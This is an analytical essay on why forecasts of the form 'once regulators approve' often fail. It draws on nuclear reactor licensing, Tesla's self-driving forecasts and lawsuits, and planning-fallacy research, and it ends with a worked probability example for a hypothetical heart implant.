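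All 54 of Japan's reactors closed within about a year of the 2011 earthquake and tsunami. Fifteen have returned to service after upgrades to meet new rules, 21 will never reopen, and the rest are still shut. Germany went further and phased out all 17 of its reactors. Nobody could have predicted from these plants' original licenses that they would lose permission to run, so a long-range nuclear forecast has to include the chance that a distant accident will change policy at home.

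It is harder to establish how much of the cost of building a reactor comes from rules and how much from inexperience, design changes and poor management. Comparing Vogtle with Summer doesn't separate these causes, because both had the same regulator and ran far over budget. China offers a partial check because it has its own regulator and much more recent experience of building reactors. Even there, a new type of small gas-cooled reactor took 11 years to build and entered commercial operation in December 2023. Vogtle 3, which has five times the capacity, took about as long from license to operation. American rules can't explain the Chinese delay, so some of the time probably comes from building a design for the first time.

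Yasir Arafat, the president of Aalo Atomics, an American reactor company, also emphasizes construction skills. "The hardest problem in nuclear was never the physics", he said in July 2026, "our country simply forgot how to build." He said this in a government announcement that credited regulatory reform, where he could easily have blamed the old rules.

"Once the license is granted" is a poor condition for a forecast whichever side of the dispute is right, because a license leaves most of the cost of the rules in place and does nothing about the cost of inexperience. The dispute matters more to a legislator, because loosening the rules would make reactors much cheaper only if the rules are the main reason they are expensive.

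For plants starting up in 2031, the Energy Information Administration expects nuclear electricity to cost 8.8 cents per kilowatt-hour after tax credits, compared with 7.7 cents for gas, 5.8 for solar and 5.7 for onshore wind. Reform would have to cut the cost of nuclear electricity by about an eighth to match gas and by about a third to match wind or solar. A utility might accept a smaller cut, since a reactor also runs at night and in calm weather.

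### Three test reactors by the Fourth of July

The United States is now testing how much it can achieve by approving reactors faster. On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One required the Energy Department to approve at least three test reactors, with the goal of reaching *criticality*, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in each of them by 4 July 2026. The department could approve them under its own legal authority, without the NRC.

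The Department of Energy (2026) announced that reactors built by Antares, Valar Atomics and Deployable Energy reached criticality in June, and that Aalo's followed early on 4 July itself. Aalo had broken ground less than a year before. A skeptic who had applied the 14% base rate to these reactors would have been badly wrong. Their success is also good evidence that the need for permission had been holding back companies that wanted to run a small test.

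The department had selected 11 projects in August 2025, so at least seven of them missed the scheduled date. World Nuclear News' *US test reactors achieve milestones* (2026) reports that by early August one of the seven, Oklo's reactor, had reached criticality, while Deep Fission's underground reactor had only just received approval of its safety design.

The goal was also much easier than supplying electricity. Aalo's test was at "zero power", where the chain reaction sustains itself but produces almost no heat. A test reactor doesn't need customers or a competitive price, and it can prove a design without years of fuel. To sell electricity to the grid, these companies would still need a license from the NRC, although another of the orders directed the NRC to create a faster route for designs that the Energy Department has tested.

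The NRC has become faster too. In March 2024, TerraPower applied for a permit to build a 345-megawatt reactor in Wyoming. The NRC planned a 27-month review and finished in 18 months (World Nuclear News' *NRC issues construction permit for first Natrium plant*). It approved the permit in March 2026, the first for a commercial reactor in nearly a decade, and TerraPower began building in April (Nuclear News' *TerraPower begins construction on Natrium power plant in Kemmerer* (2026)).

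TerraPower started construction less than two months after approval, as the optimists would predict. It had already arranged the rest: a site beside a retiring coal plant, where it had been doing non-nuclear work since June 2024, and a federal promise to pay half the cost, up to $1.6 billion. It expects to finish in 2030. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* notes that the permit covers only construction, so TerraPower will need a second approval before it can operate the plant.

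Even reopening a closed plant, which should be easier than building a new one, takes time. In July 2025, the NRC cleared the Palisades plant in Michigan to load fuel. The owner had a $1.52 billion federal loan guarantee and help from the state. A year later, neither Palisades nor any other permanently closed American reactor had restarted.

### Fuel and money

Several of the new designs need a fuel that companies can't yet buy in quantity. Ordinary reactors use uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are uranium-235, the type that splits easily. TerraPower's reactor and some others need between 5% and 20%, a grade called HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium). An interviewer for POWER Magazine told TerraPower's chief executive that the shortage had delayed the Wyoming plant by two years. If that is right, the delay was more than twice as long as the nine months saved by the NRC's faster review.

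The shortage won't end soon. Centrus, an American enrichment company, delivered 900 kilograms of HALEU to the Energy Department in June 2025 and was due to deliver another 900 kilograms over the following year. Antares, whose reactor was among the four that met the July deadline, has signed a contract with Centrus for deliveries beginning "by the end of the decade" (World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026)). In January 2026 the Energy Department awarded $1.8 billion to two companies to build HALEU capacity. GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, found that supply may still fall short of demand in the near term and that the department has not documented any analysis of whether its awards are large enough.

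Large reactors like those at Vogtle use ordinary fuel, so money matters more for them. The executive orders aim for ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and the administration plans to lend $17.5 billion to support them (Patteson, 2026, *Nuclear developers hit Trump’s July 4 deadline*). That is $1.75 billion per reactor, less than a third of the $6 billion per reactor the government guaranteed at Vogtle. Private lenders and electricity customers would have to provide the rest and would want to know who pays if costs overrun again. A bill now before Congress would provide government support for overruns.

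If all ten reactors start in 2030 and take as long as Vogtle 3 took from license to operation, they will begin supplying electricity around 2041. They could well be faster, because crews and suppliers can learn from the first two and because the NRC updated and renewed its certification of the AP1000 design in October 2026 (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026).

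The orders' longer-term goal of 400 GW of nuclear capacity by 2050 is far harder to meet. The country has about 97 GW, so even if no existing reactor closes, it would have to add 12.6 GW a year for 24 years. The world added an average of 5.9 GW a year over a recent five-year period, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA increases nuclear growth projections*.

Still, the 14% base rate may be too pessimistic for the next group of licenses. Slow growth in electricity demand hurt nuclear power in the 1980s and again after 2008, but demand is now rising, partly because of data centers. Data center operators have signed contracts with new and existing nuclear plants, which gives lenders a reason to expect repayment. TerraPower has gone from permit to construction faster than most of the companies licensed between 2012 and 2018, several of which never started building.

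The two proposed Lee reactors in South Carolina will be a good test, because their owner, Duke Energy, has held licenses for them since December 2016. On 16 November 2026 the North Carolina Utilities Commission, which regulates Duke in the neighboring state, allowed the company to prepare amendments to those licenses. The commission's *Issues Order on Carbon Plan and Integrated Resource Plan* (2026) also extends Duke's permission to spend up to $440 million on developing nuclear projects. But the commission will hold a conference in 2027 on costs, financing, construction risks and customer protection before any decision to build. In the same order it approved plans for about 3,800 megawatts of new gas plants, most of which could be running by 2033.

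## Why forecasters leave conditions out

Many of the conditions left out of forecasts for reactors, drones and gene therapies were easy to find in advance. Forecasters often had the information and didn't use it. Psychologists have found several habits of thought that could explain this, and companies can also benefit from forecasts that mention only regulatory approval.

### Planning one's own work

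People commit the *planning fallacy* when they believe their own project will go to plan even though they know that most similar projects have run late. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) measured it among 37 psychology students who were close to finishing a thesis. On average, the students expected to submit in 33.9 days but took 55.5. That average excludes four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% met their own best estimate. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by then.

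Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of coursework. Plans for doing the work made up 71% of their thoughts. Only 3% were about things that might go wrong, and 1% were about problems with earlier work. The students were 83.5% sure, on average, that they would finish on time, but only 43.6% did.

In another experiment, students who had just described when they usually finished similar assignments were still too optimistic about a new one. The bias disappeared only among students who also had to describe how problems they had met before could make them finish this one at their usual time. In that group, 60% finished by the date they predicted, compared with 29% of students who had no reminder. Their predictions were no closer to the actual finishing dates on average, but they were as likely to be too late as too early.

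A student's thesis is a much smaller project than a robotaxi, which takes a large company many years to develop. The closest evidence Buehler and colleagues cite is a 1970 study by Kidd, in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power station overhauls would take. They also mention the Sydney Opera House, which opened ten years late at more than 14 times its original budget. But they note that people who promote public projects may give low estimates on purpose, so the opera house is weaker evidence of an honest mistake.

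The bias also seems limited to a person's own tasks. Students predicted they would finish an assignment in 5.5 days on average and took 6.8, while other students predicted they would take 8.5. If companies behave like these students, they should be too optimistic about their own engineering and, if anything, too pessimistic about the regulator. Tesla fits this pattern, since it was years late even in Texas, where it needed little permission. But the FDA greatly overestimated how many gene therapies other organizations would get ready for approval by 2025, which doesn't fit.

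### Long chains and short lists

A forecaster who thinks of every condition can still overestimate the chance that all of them will be met. In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between gambling on one event and gambling on a series of events. Their choices suggested that they judged the series too much by the probability of each event, and so overestimated the chance that all of them would happen. Seven independent steps with a 90% chance each, for example, have only a 48% chance of all succeeding. People also underestimated the chance that at least one of several events would happen, so forecasters may underestimate the chance that something will go wrong.

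*Exploring the overestimation of conjunctive probabilities* (Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny, 2013) describes a similar result from 1976. People estimated how likely someone was to have each of two attributes, and how likely they were to have both. Their estimates for having both closely followed the product of the separate estimates but were systematically higher.

These results apply only in part to technology. The conditions for a real product are often linked, since a company with a good aircraft will find it easier to get both a permit and investors. An estimate of the chance that all the conditions will be met may therefore be right even if it is higher than the separate probabilities multiplied together. Many companies also don't combine probabilities at all, because they mention only one condition.

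Experiments on how people treat unlisted possibilities provide better evidence about forecasts that name only the regulator. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe one of their own in *Facts vs. Fears*. They used a *fault tree*, a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, to show why a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Other people saw a tree with three of the six specific branches missing. They had to estimate the share of failures each remaining branch caused, and they should have added the share from the missing causes to "all other problems".

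| Who saw the short tree | "All other problems" in the full tree | What it should have been in the short tree | What people said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first short tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second short tree | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Car mechanics | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, as almost as insensitive as the students, which may slightly understate the difference between the groups. The mechanics moved 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", while the students moved 16% or 28%, depending on the tree. Only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the short one, so the difference could be chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) also reports that people who knew more about a subject were less biased, although they still didn't adjust fully.

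In a second study, people who saw a short tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. This is the closest parallel to the drone company's announcement, because a reader who sees only one thing that could stop the service, the regulator, will probably overestimate the service's chances.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers a general explanation, which is that people judge the probability of a description, and a more detailed description of the same event usually seems more likely. To keep people from taking a question about a possibility as a hint that it was likely, Tversky and Koehler let the last digit of each person's phone number determine which family size to ask about. The estimates for the different sizes still added up to more than 100%.

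Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same effect in doctors. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of the doctors estimated the probability of two diagnoses and of "none of the above", and their average for "none of the above" was 50%. The others saw three more diagnoses on the list, and their average estimates for those three plus "none of the above" added up to 69%. In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart attack patient. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

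The effect doesn't always appear. In a master's thesis, Leblanc (1996) suggested alternative diagnoses to novice diagnosticians, and their belief in the original diagnosis didn't fall as support theory predicts. Tversky and Koehler found a weaker effect when people judged frequencies. Asking "Of 100 companies with this permit, how many reached ten cities?" may therefore produce a better answer than asking about one company.

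None of these experiments tested forecasts about regulated products, but there is little reason to expect technology forecasters to do better than the mechanics, who had seen many cars that wouldn't start. Few people have watched even a dozen new technologies go from approval to wide use. Engineers can also be badly overconfident on unfamiliar problems. Slovic and colleagues cite a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the correct height, and none of the seven ranges did.

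### What a company gains by naming the regulator

A company that says it is waiting for approval has someone else to blame if the product is late. In 2013, Amazon called the FAA the main obstacle, although Bezos expected the engineering to take years more. For more than a year, Tesla cited the need for a California approval that it had not applied for.

These statements may have been sincere. Buehler and colleagues found that people tend to attribute their own late work to temporary causes specific to that occasion. A permit delay fits that description, so a manager can easily attribute the last delay to the regulator and see no reason to expect another. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company's managers are shifting blame on purpose or believe their own explanation.

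Securities law also affects how American companies word their forecasts. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 created a *safe harbor* that protects companies from some investor lawsuits over forward-looking statements. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla*, a law firm's summary of a 2021 ruling, explains that even an aspirational goal can qualify if it comes with meaningful cautionary language. The case concerned Tesla's 2017 goal of making 5,000 cars a week. Factory staff had suggested to Musk that the goal was unreasonable, but the court ruled that this alone did not establish intent to deceive.

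The safe harbor gives companies a reason to disclose conditions, but they can do so in a separate list of risks without qualifying the headline forecast. Readers can look for hidden conditions in that list, but it is a poor guide to which risks matter most, because it usually gives no probabilities and a company that wants protection has a reason to include every risk it can think of.

### The lawsuits over self-driving

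Shareholders have had little success suing over Tesla's self-driving statements. Two funds for employees of Oakland County, Michigan, led a case claiming that Tesla and Musk had misled investors between 2019 and 2023. In September 2024 a federal judge in California ruled that most of the statements fell under the safe harbor, were too general to sue over, or were not false when made (Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024)). A company can lose the safe harbor for three years after certain fraud-related orders, but the law firm Goodwin (2025) reports that Tesla's earlier settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission did not have that effect.

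The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on the safe harbor. In *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), three judges held that the funds had not adequately alleged either that the statements were false or that Tesla meant to deceive anyone. The judges found that at least four of the eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the funds had not adequately alleged that Musk didn't believe them. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology might take longer than planned, which the judges counted as evidence against an intent to deceive. The ruling does not set a precedent. The judges later refused to rehear the case, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026).

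Under the judges' reasoning, an executive who sincerely expects self-driving cars next year, and is wrong every year, has a good defense. That leaves companies with little legal reason to correct honest overoptimism. The judges did not assess the accuracy of Musk's forecasts, so the ruling doesn't show that his dates were sensible.

Other cases have gone much the same way:

- A second shareholder suit, in Texas, covers people who bought Tesla shares between April 2023 and 22 June 2025, the day the Austin service opened (CFO Dive). Ruscoe (2026), in *Tesla Wants Out Of Investor Suit Over Its Self-Driving Goals*, reports that Tesla asked the court to dismiss it because the company had already defeated "nearly identical allegations".
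- GM won the dismissal of all remaining shareholder claims against it over Cruise's technology, according to its own lawyers in Paul, Weiss' *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026).
- Tesla customers in California had won permission to sue as a group over its self-driving claims, but an appeals court threw out that order in October 2026 (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026)).

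Incentives can't fully explain overoptimistic forecasts. The students in Buehler and colleagues' study had no shares to sell, and they were just as overoptimistic when told that someone would check their accuracy. The FDA had no other regulator to blame when it overestimated its own approvals.

### When "the conditions were not met" is a fair defense

A forecaster can also supply the missing condition after the forecast has failed. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in specialists on world politics, who forecast, for example, the future of the Soviet Union and whether Quebec would leave Canada. Before the outcome, they said how confident they were in their understanding of the forces at work, and how likely each outcome would be if that understanding was right or wrong. Tetlock could then calculate how much each expert should change their mind. After the outcome, he asked how confident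 they were now and how much they agreed with various possible excuses.

Experts whose forecasts had failed lowered their confidence by less than their own earlier answers required. They were also more likely than successful forecasters to say that the conditions for their forecast had not been met, that an unexpected shock had intervened, or that the event had almost happened or was merely late. Some of them may have been right. But if experts question the conditions mainly after their forecasts fail, their theories will seem better supported than they are.

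The defense is fair if the forecaster stated the condition in advance, clearly enough for someone else to check, and the condition was not met. The drone company can use this defense if the FAA rejects its application, but not if it never applied.

A condition that the forecaster adds later may still be the true explanation, as cheap gas was for many American reactors. But a utility that promised electricity "once we have our license" without mentioning gas prices still made a failed forecast, even if the explanation can improve its next one.

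### Do we just remember the failures?

Memorable failures might be the only reason people think these forecasts usually fail. Slovic and colleagues report a comparison of two American newspapers with death statistics. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. People's estimates of deaths from each cause correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths the papers reported. Similarly, a famous executive's missed launch date gets attention, while few people hear about a medicine that reaches patients on schedule.

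The technology analyst Benedict Evans argues in *Not even wrong* that remembering past successes or failures doesn't help to predict the next case, because people laughed at the Wright brothers and also at inventions that never worked. He recommends asking what would have to change for a technology to succeed. His example of a technology that might stall short of its goal was the self-driving car, though Waymo has since done much to allay that concern.

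Selective memory doesn't explain results that come from complete lists, such as the finding that two of the 14 reactors the NRC licensed are running. But selection can affect which lists people choose. Someone who studies nuclear power because it is known for delays has selected for failure, even if they include every license. A study of Covid-19 vaccines would have given a very different result.

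### Do technology forecasts miss anyway?

Forecasts that assume approval may also fail because most technology forecasts are too optimistic. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016), a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reports that Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts were rated accurate, although Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of them.

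The four best-rated forecasts included widespread use of computers in business and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The four worst included human hibernation, twice, and mining with nuclear explosives. None of the eight mentions a regulator. Nuclear mining would certainly have needed permission, but hibernation failed because nobody learned how to do it.

Muehlhauser acknowledges limits to this evidence. Nobody has a set of forecasts from other experts of the time for comparison, and many of the 100 are so vague that the judges disagreed about them. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict particular events. Muehlhauser still concludes that they were hugely overconfident, partly because they listed other innovations separately as "less likely" and gave some of those odds as high as five to one in favor. The 100 must have seemed likelier still, which implies a probability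 above 83% for each. The failures also include forecasts that the judges thought might yet come true, so some were late rather than wrong.

Even so, more than half of these forecasts missed a deadline 33 years away, apparently without any condition about approval. A high failure rate among forecasts that assume approval is therefore not enough to show that the assumption is to blame. The three explanations do predict different results for a researcher who starts from a complete list:

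| Main cause | Failure rate in the complete list | Forecasts that assume approval, compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| We remember the failures | Much lower than among famous cases | About the same |
| Technology forecasts are generally too optimistic | High | About the same |
| Forecasters treat approval as the last obstacle | High where they assume approval | Clearly higher |

The list could contain every dated product forecast that companies in one industry made on earnings calls over ten years. Before looking up the results, the researcher would record which forecasts assumed approval, and afterwards would set aside those where approval never came. Keeping to one industry matters because products that need approval, such as reactors and medicines, also tend to take longer to build and test than products that don't.

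None of the lists mentioned so far is large enough to show whether forecasts that assume approval fail more often. Only two of Musk's nine failed forecasts about autonomy in 2019 and 2020 mention approval. If 55% of ordinary forecasts fail, as in the list for 2000, and 75% of those that assume approval fail, a researcher would need roughly 90 forecasts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

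An experiment could test more directly whether leaving conditions out causes the errors. A researcher would choose several dozen newly approved products and ask two randomly chosen groups of forecasters to predict how widely people will use each one in three years. One group would first list everything besides approval that wide use depends on. If that group's forecasts were no more accurate, leaving conditions out would probably not be the main cause of the errors.

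## Put numbers on the conditions and the delays

A forecaster who has listed the conditions still has to turn them into a probability and a date. Suppose that a small medical company announces in December 2026, "Once the FDA approves our heart implant, 500 hospitals will be using it by the end of 2030." The company is invented, and so are the probabilities below. Most of its patients would be over 65 and insured by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. An analyst could estimate the company's chances in six steps:

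1. List what the outcome needs after approval.
2. Find out how often comparable products reached a similar outcome.
3. Estimate the chance of each condition, assuming the earlier ones are met.
4. Estimate how long each condition will take.
5. Combine the chances and the delays.
6. Compare the result with the base rate, and account for any difference.

The analyst lists three conditions besides approval. The company must raise the money to expand (finance), make enough implants (supply), and get Medicare to pay for them and 500 hospitals to order them (demand).

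### Find comparable cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of the second step while writing a textbook. In the 1970s he led a team designing a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year, the members privately wrote down how long they would need to finish a draft, and their answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and that he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average.

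Fox had first estimated about two years, because he had not thought to connect what he knew about other teams with the forecast for this one. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, calls the accuracy of Fox's second answer a fluke that proves little. But the outcome did show that the team's estimate was far too short. Fox's base rate was for finishing a textbook, so it would have been a poor guide to whether schools would teach from it.

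Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called a forecast built from a project's own plan the *inside view*, and one built from the results of similar projects the *outside view*. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo blamed the inside view for overoptimistic forecasts.

*Reference-class forecasting* is a method for taking the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes three steps: choosing a class of similar past projects, finding the distribution of their results, and placing the new project in that distribution. The rail projects in its data cost on average 44.7% more than forecast and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers. In an example from *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), a British railway initially estimated at £4 billion needs another £1.6 billion for an even chance of staying within budget,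 or another £2.7 billion to reduce the risk of an overrun to 10%.

For the implant, Medicare's past decisions are a useful reference class. MedTech Dive reports on a study of 64 novel devices and diagnostic tests that the FDA had authorized. Fewer than 30% had even nominal Medicare coverage three years later, and the median wait was 5.7 years. Only 28 of the 64 had coverage by the end of the study. Averaging the waits of those 28 would give too low a figure, because the other 36 were still waiting.

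The implant can't reach 500 hospitals without Medicare coverage, so its chance of reaching them can't exceed its chance of being covered. If it is typical of these devices, its chance of reaching 500 hospitals within three years of approval is below 0.3.

### Estimate each chance given the earlier ones

The analyst now sets the base rate aside and considers the company's own plans, which look sound. The analyst gives approval by the end of 2028 a probability of 0.7. Finance, supply and demand are each given 0.8, assuming the conditions before it are met.

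0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.36

The company is likely to meet each condition on its own, but it will probably miss at least one of the four. Even if approval were certain, the chance of meeting the other three would be only 0.51.

The analyst should estimate the probability of each condition given everything that comes before it. For example, how likely is the company to make enough implants if the FDA has approved the implant and the company has raised its money? Many people would instead estimate how likely the company is to make enough implants whether or not those things happen. Multiplying those estimates gives the wrong result if the conditions share a cause.

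Suppose that finance, supply and demand all depend on whether the implant works much better than existing drugs. If it does, each condition has a 0.95 chance. If it doesn't, each has a 0.65 chance. The two cases are equally likely, so each condition considered alone still has a 0.8 chance. The chance of meeting all three is different:

| | Chance of each condition | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|
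| Implant works much better than drugs | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Implant works little better than drugs | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Average of the two cases | 0.80 | 0.57 |

The correct figure is 0.57, higher than the 0.51 from multiplying three separate chances of 0.8, because each success makes the next more likely. If investors put up the money, the implant is more likely to work well, which raises the chance of supply to 0.83. If the company meets the supply condition too, the chance of demand rises to 0.85. An analyst who estimated each chance assuming the earlier conditions had been met would have written down 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85, and multiplying those gives the correct figure.

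Shared causes raise the overall chance from 0.36 to 0.40 in this example, assuming they don't affect approval. Meeting one condition can also make another less likely. If the company spends so much on its factory that it can't pay a sales team, meeting the supply condition lowers the chance of meeting the demand condition, and multiplying the separate chances gives too high a figure.

### Ask how the approval will come

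All the later estimates depend on what an approval reveals about the product. Suppose that half of all implants submitted to a regulator are ready for wide use. A strict regulator approves 80% of the ready ones and 10% of the others. A lenient regulator approves 90% of the ready ones and 70% of the others. Out of 1,000 implants:

| | Strict regulator | Lenient regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Ready and approved | 400 | 450 |
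| Not ready but approved | 50 | 350 |
| All approved | 450 | 800 |
| Share of approved implants that are ready | 89% | 56% |

Replacing the strict regulator with the lenient one raises the chance of approval from 0.45 to 0.80, but an approved implant is then much less likely to be ready. An analyst who forgot to lower the chance of readiness would put the chance of an approved and ready implant at 0.71 (0.80 × 0.89). The correct figure is 0.45, only slightly more than the 0.40 under the strict regulator.

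Forecasters who write "once regulators approve" should therefore say how they expect approval to come. Approval under the existing standard is strong evidence that the product is ready. Approval that comes because a new government has lowered the standard is weaker evidence, and the product may have more trouble afterwards. For example, Medicare might want further trials before paying for the implant, in which case 0.8 would be too high a probability for demand.

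A regulator that hires more reviewers can reach the same decisions sooner. This brings the approval date forward without lowering the standard, so the 89% doesn't change. The strict regulator isn't necessarily better, because it turns away 100 ready implants in every 1,000, twice as many as the lenient regulator, and some patients may suffer without those implants.

### Allow for the slowest task

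Suppose the company has enough cash to start work on finance, supply and demand on the day of approval. Each task, if it succeeds, takes either one year or three, with equal chance, so it takes two years on average. If all three succeed and their durations are independent, the company will take 2.75 years on average to finish them, because there is a seven in eight chance that at least one takes three years.

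But the company needs all three, so it has to wait for the slowest. If the tasks are independent, the chance that all of them take one year is only 1 in 8. The other 7 times in 8, at least one takes three years, so the whole effort does too.

(1/8 × 1 year) + (7/8 × 3 years) = 2.75 years

A company that promised to finish in two years would be late seven times out of eight, even though its estimate for each task was right on average. Adding more tasks of the same kind would bring the average completion time closer to three years. A shared cause helps here too, because if the same thing made all three tasks fast or all three slow, the average would be two years. Working on the tasks at the same time is still much faster than doing them one after another, which would take six years on average.

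Engineers have known about this problem since the early days of project scheduling. In 1959 the team planning the US Navy's Polaris missile program published PERT, the Program Evaluation and Review Technique. PERT asks for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each activity, and combines them into an average:

average = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

PERT then adds up the averages along the *critical path*, the longest chain of activities that have to follow one another. This ignores the chance that another chain will take longer. *M-PERT. A manual project duration estimation technique for teaching scheduling basics* (Ballesteros-Pérez, 2017) notes that PERT's creators admitted in their original paper that its estimates were "always too small".

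The US Air Force commissioned a study from the RAND Corporation because PERT kept producing errors in the same direction. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) examined the method's assumptions separately. Errors in the durations of single activities partly canceled out, and the exact shape of the probability distribution hardly mattered. The serious error came from parallel paths. According to Ballesteros-Pérez, they found that PERT predicts too early a finish unless one path is clearly longer than all the others. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which PERT would have made a manager's chances of finishing on time look very good when they were very poor.

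Schedulers now call this *merge bias* because it arises where several paths meet. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and adding a third such test reduces it to 22%. GAO also describes a Coast Guard cutter under construction, where 57 tasks fed into one critical milestone that was already five days behind. Even if the tasks had been independent and each 99% likely to finish on time, the chance that all 57 would do so was only 56%. The program's managers had listed only one risk for the 3,920 remaining activities.

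Few real tasks take exactly one year or three. For more complicated cases, the analyst can run a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a random duration for every task, repeats this thousands of times, and counts how often the whole project finishes by the deadline.

### Use adoption studies as a rough check

Reaching 500 hospitals is a modest goal. Forecasts of much wider use can use economists' measurements of how long past technologies took to spread. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*. They found an average lag of 41 years, with a drop from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000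 ones.

These studies don't justify adding 15 years to an approval date. They measure the lag from a technology's invention, often long before any approval, to its arrival in a country, often long before wide use. The recent fall in the lag may also be partly an illusion, because the slowest of the new technologies are probably missing from the average. A technology invented in 2005, for example, could not have shown a 30-year lag by now.

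After a technology arrives, the share of people or firms using it often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

share at time *t* = ceiling / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here *b* sets how fast use spreads, and *a* sets the date at which the curve starts to rise steeply. If the ceiling is 100%, the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same factor every year. Suppose 1% of hospitals use the implant and this ratio doubles annually. Half will use it after about 6.6 years, and 90% after nearly ten. A forecaster can use this calculation to check whether a claim about wide use requires implausibly fast growth.

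Fink and colleagues point out that the curve fits the share of adopters but often doesn't fit how much each one uses the technology. A hospital that has fitted one implant counts as an adopter, just like a hospital that fits one every day. The curve may also level off far below 100%, as it seems to for bone-marrow transplants among sickle cell patients.

Rodney Brooks, whose robotaxi predictions held up well, expects still longer delays. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, 2026) puts numbers on four speeds that he thinks people confuse. He estimates that hype can appear within a year, while a research idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration. Software then typically takes 20 years or more to reach use at scale, and hardware takes longer. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of deployment at scale. Linux, a free operating system,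 dates from 1991, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. In 1987, Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a German freeway.

Brooks chose these examples, so they don't give a base rate. When a reader suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, he called this the "this time is different mistake". The fall in adoption lags at least partly supports the reader, though Brooks is writing about use at scale, not a technology's arrival in a country.

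Brooks's time scales are most useful for deciding which years to count in a forecast. An approved product has normally left the laboratory, so adding 10 to 20 years of research to its forecast would be a mistake. But if Brooks is right, someone who goes straight from a promising demonstration to thinking about its economic effects has skipped several decades.

### Combine the estimates and compare them with the base rate

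Suppose that approval, if it comes by the end of 2028, is equally likely to come at the end of 2027 or the end of 2028. The table combines the implant's chances and delays, using the original estimate of 0.8 for each later condition and treating the three delays as independent.

| Approval at the end of | Chance of this | Chance of meeting the other three conditions | Chance of doing so by the end of 2030 | Product |
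|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.18 |
| 2028 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.125 | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.70 | | | 0.20 |

If approval comes at the end of 2027, even the slowest task finishes in time. If it comes a year later, all three tasks have to finish within a year. The delays reduce the probability from 0.36 to 0.20, and nearly all of that 0.20 comes from cases where approval arrives at the end of 2027.

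The estimate still conflicts with the base rate. The analyst gives the company a 0.51 chance of reaching 500 hospitals within three years of approval, although fewer than 30% of comparable devices had Medicare coverage by then. The 0.8 for demand must be the main source of the optimism. The analyst might have good reason to keep it if Medicare already pays for a very similar implant, but the company's confidence isn't enough, since most of the companies in the study were presumably confident too.

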